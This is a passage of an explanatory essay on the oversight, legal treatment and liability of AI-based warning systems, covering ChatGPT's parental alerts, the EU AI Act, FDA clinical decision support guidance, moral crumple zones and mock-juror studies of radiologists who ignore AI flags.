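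ChatGPT has had alerts for parents of teenagers since 2025. The parent and teenager must first link their accounts, with one inviting the other and the other accepting. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that automated systems look for prompts that indicate serious self-harm concerns, and that a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* states that if the reviewers find such signs, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. OpenAI tells the parent that there may be a serious concern and provides links to support resources. Parents can opt out of the alerts.

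The software and its reviewers work in series, like the alarms and operators that Sorkin and Woods modelled. The software can flag doubtful conversations because people check them before a parent hears anything. However, this means that strangers read some of a teenager's most private messages, including messages that turn out to be harmless.

A false alarm here harms the teenager more than the parent. It might reveal something the teenager had chosen not to discuss at home, and if the parent is the cause of the distress, even a correct alert could make things worse. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave the system with less to detect. CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety* reports that OpenAI expects some false alarms and promises to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need.

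A school counsellor follows a similar rule by keeping most conversations private but telling someone when a child's life may be in danger. The comparison supports narrow alerts about serious danger, but not other uses of the same conversations. Yet OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists a setting, on by default, that lets the company use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. This is the kind of reuse that concerns Yeung, although a parent can turn it off.

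Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI also began telling parents when it bans a teenager whose account is linked to theirs for breaking its rules on violence. OpenAI has already acted when the parent reads the message. The alert may also protect other people from the teenager, which is a stronger reason to override the teenager's wishes than protecting the teenager alone.

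An independent test suggests that the alerts often don't arrive. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts without triggering an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count in its title and adds that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts. Two in 450 is not a detection rate, since one conversation can contain many prompts and not all of them would justify an alert. A parent who assumes that no alert means no problem is relying on the system in Meyer's sense, and may ask fewer questions than a parent who never linked the accounts.

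### Who oversees the overseer under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It can also cover AI-over-the-loop systems, in which the AI oversees a person. The Act defines AI by its outputs, which include predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, and a system that only warns can count as high-risk. If it does, somebody will have to be able to oversee it once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

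*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work with software that highlights possible bleeding on brain scans. The paper divides the arrangement into two layers. In the task layer, a radiologist reads the scan with help from the software, which also checks for the radiologist's mistakes. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the software's accuracy is drifting.

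A hospital might instead appoint the radiologist who uses the software as its overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles, but say that the designers must then address the conflict between the roles. They also argue that legal oversight requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, not just someone in a position to intervene. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

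False alarms and misses call for different kinds of oversight. A radiologist can reject a false mark, but the power to override the software doesn't help when it fails to mark a bleed, because there is nothing to reject. Finding misses requires someone to compare many scans with what later happened to the patients, which Gaube and colleagues would call systemic oversight. They warn that poor oversight arrangements can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

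Article 5 of the Act bans the use of AI for subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An alert that secretly steered patients toward a dangerous drug might fall under the ban. An exaggerated lane warning that only annoyed drivers would not, because the harm must be significant.

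The same article bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals, which explain the Act's provisions, exclude physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotions and give detecting tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example. The haulage firm may therefore use its cameras to detect closing eyelids. If it also used them to identify drivers who seemed angry or bored with their work, the ban would probably apply. If managers used the fatigue data to evaluate drivers, the system could count as high-risk, because the Act puts AI that monitors and evaluates workers in that category.

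European data protection law may treat a warning as a decision if people follow it closely enough. The law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Baum and Laux cite *SCHUFA*, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision when lenders rely heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. By similar reasoning, if a bank froze every account its fraud detector flagged, it would be hard to say that the detector only informs staff.

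### Alerts that leave no time to check

In American law, it matters whether a clinician has time to check a warning. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where they work, applies the law's four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

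The fourth condition decides the status of many urgent alerts. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency's reason is that it expects automation bias, including omission errors, to increase when people have to act urgently.

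Some of the agency's examples are almost identical except for their urgency.

| FDA would not normally enforce device rules | FDA would keep the software under its oversight |
|---|---|
| A notice that two drugs interact | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |
| An estimate of a patient's future risk of heart trouble | The same estimate for the next 24 hours |
| A recommended course of care for chronic back pain | A recommended course of care for acute back pain after an injury |

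The examples on the left must also meet the other conditions. Software that gives one specific answer instead of several options normally fails the third condition, but the agency says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

Until 2026 the agency treated urgency under the third condition. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington concludes that moving it to the fourth changed little in practice, and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical. A sepsis alarm is clearly time-critical. An alert about failing kidneys is harder to classify, because doctors may have hours or even days to respond.

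Lack of time also explains why aviation rules require pilots to follow TCAS instructions. The FDA's guidance addresses the same problem in medicine by subjecting the software to device regulation, so that someone else can examine it before a doctor has to rely on it. The guidance doesn't require doctors to follow an alarm. The two approaches complement each other, since requiring people to obey a machine is only reasonable if someone has tested it well.

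Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even if software that gives the same recommendations to doctors would. Patients usually have less training to judge a warning. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

### The person closest to the accident

A warning system leaves the last step to a person, which makes that person easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens with automation generally. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

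One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots let the aircraft stall. The pilots made serious mistakes and ignored the stall warning for much of the descent, but the warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it started again when a pilot lowered the nose, so at times the correct response seemed to make things worse.

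Operators can still be at fault under Elish's account. A lorry driver who ignores three accurate drowsiness alarms to finish a delivery deserves some of the blame for what follows, and the firm may deserve some too if it would have punished the driver for stopping.

Lawmakers can create crumple zones by accident. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise policymakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human without considering how the two will work together. The paper lists nine roles the person might have, including correcting errors, being accountable and simply being a "warm body". Someone appointed to be accountable may lack the time or information to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to address the whole system of people and machines.

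### What mock jurors thought of an ignored alert

An organisation that logs its alerts creates evidence against anyone who disregards one. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein tested how much such evidence might matter in court. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions with no AI, with an AI that had also missed the problem, or with an AI that had found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

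| Brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56% |
| **AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
| **AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong** | About 33% |
| **AI found the bleed** | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed, and somewhat less likely when the AI had missed it, at least if they knew the AI's error rate. Brown University reports that information about error rates made participants more lenient.

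Error rates matter because jurors in a lawsuit see a very unrepresentative alert. Suppose the software flags 100 scans and only eight show a real bleed. A radiologist who rejects the 92 false flags and accepts seven of the eight real ones has judged 99% of the flags correctly, but the jury hears only about the missed bleed that harmed a patient. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to them. When an AI has flagged the scan, the abnormality is already marked before the trial begins.

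The percentages are a poor guide to how many lawsuits would succeed, because the study used written cases, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was harsher than another to begin with.

The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, 53% did. In the earlier research on cancer searches, people missed fewer cancers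 when they searched before seeing the computer's marks. Reading first could therefore help both patients and doctors, though it takes extra time, and the second reading didn't help the patient in this scenario.

Fear of such judgments could lead people to treat a warning almost as an order. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI because, if they are wrong, the disagreement "will be used against" them. A radiologist who followed up all 100 flags in the example would send 92 patients for needless tests. The burden of those tests falls on the patients and whoever pays for their care, so the radiologist can end up acting on much weaker evidence than would be best overall.

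Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports a similar result from an older survey experiment with 2,000 American adults. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

Destroying the logs would relieve some of this pressure but also remove evidence that can protect people. In the Nairobi study of AI Consult, a clinician may never have seen the red alerts about an infant who died, because alerts did not yet appear reliably. A log of what was on the screen could clear such a clinician. To judge an ignored alert fairly, a court would also need to know how many alerts the person received that day and how often they were warranted.

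### What the maker may owe

Suing the maker instead has been difficult in medicine. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, observed in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from December 2026. Courts have had little chance to decide what this means for warnings, so what follows describes the arguments rather than settled law.

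A missing warning doesn't by itself show that the product was defective, because every alert threshold misses some dangers. A claim is stronger if the maker advertised a detection rate the system didn't achieve, or if a practical alternative design would have caught the danger. It is also stronger if the system had stopped working without making this clear, since the user would have taken its silence to mean there was no danger.

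A late warning may be no better than none, so the maker needs to know how long people take to respond as well as how quickly the detector works. American courts sometimes assess negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a faster processor would cost £5 per car and prevent one £1 million crash for every 100,000 cars. The expected saving is £10 per car, so leaving the processor out looks negligent. If it prevented one such crash for every 500,000 cars, the saving would be £2, and leaving it out would be easier to defend.

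If a system warns too often, its maker can argue that it detected the danger and the user ignored it. But experiments have repeatedly shown that frequent false alarms slow people down or lead them to ignore alarms, so a maker can foresee this and should design for it. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms will cause some misses, however, and a single miss makes a much clearer lawsuit than many needless warnings. Makers may therefore warn too often to protect themselves, just as doctors may order too many tests. A maker that had measured how people responded at several thresholds could better defend its choice.

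Sometimes the organisation that runs a warning system, rather than its maker, sets the alert threshold. A hospital might lower it against the maker's advice and overwhelm its nurses with alerts, or a haulage firm might turn down an alarm because drivers complained. At Überlingen, maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert without explicit notice to the controller. In cases like these, the organisation running the system is more directly responsible for the failed warning than the company that built the system or the person it was meant to warn.
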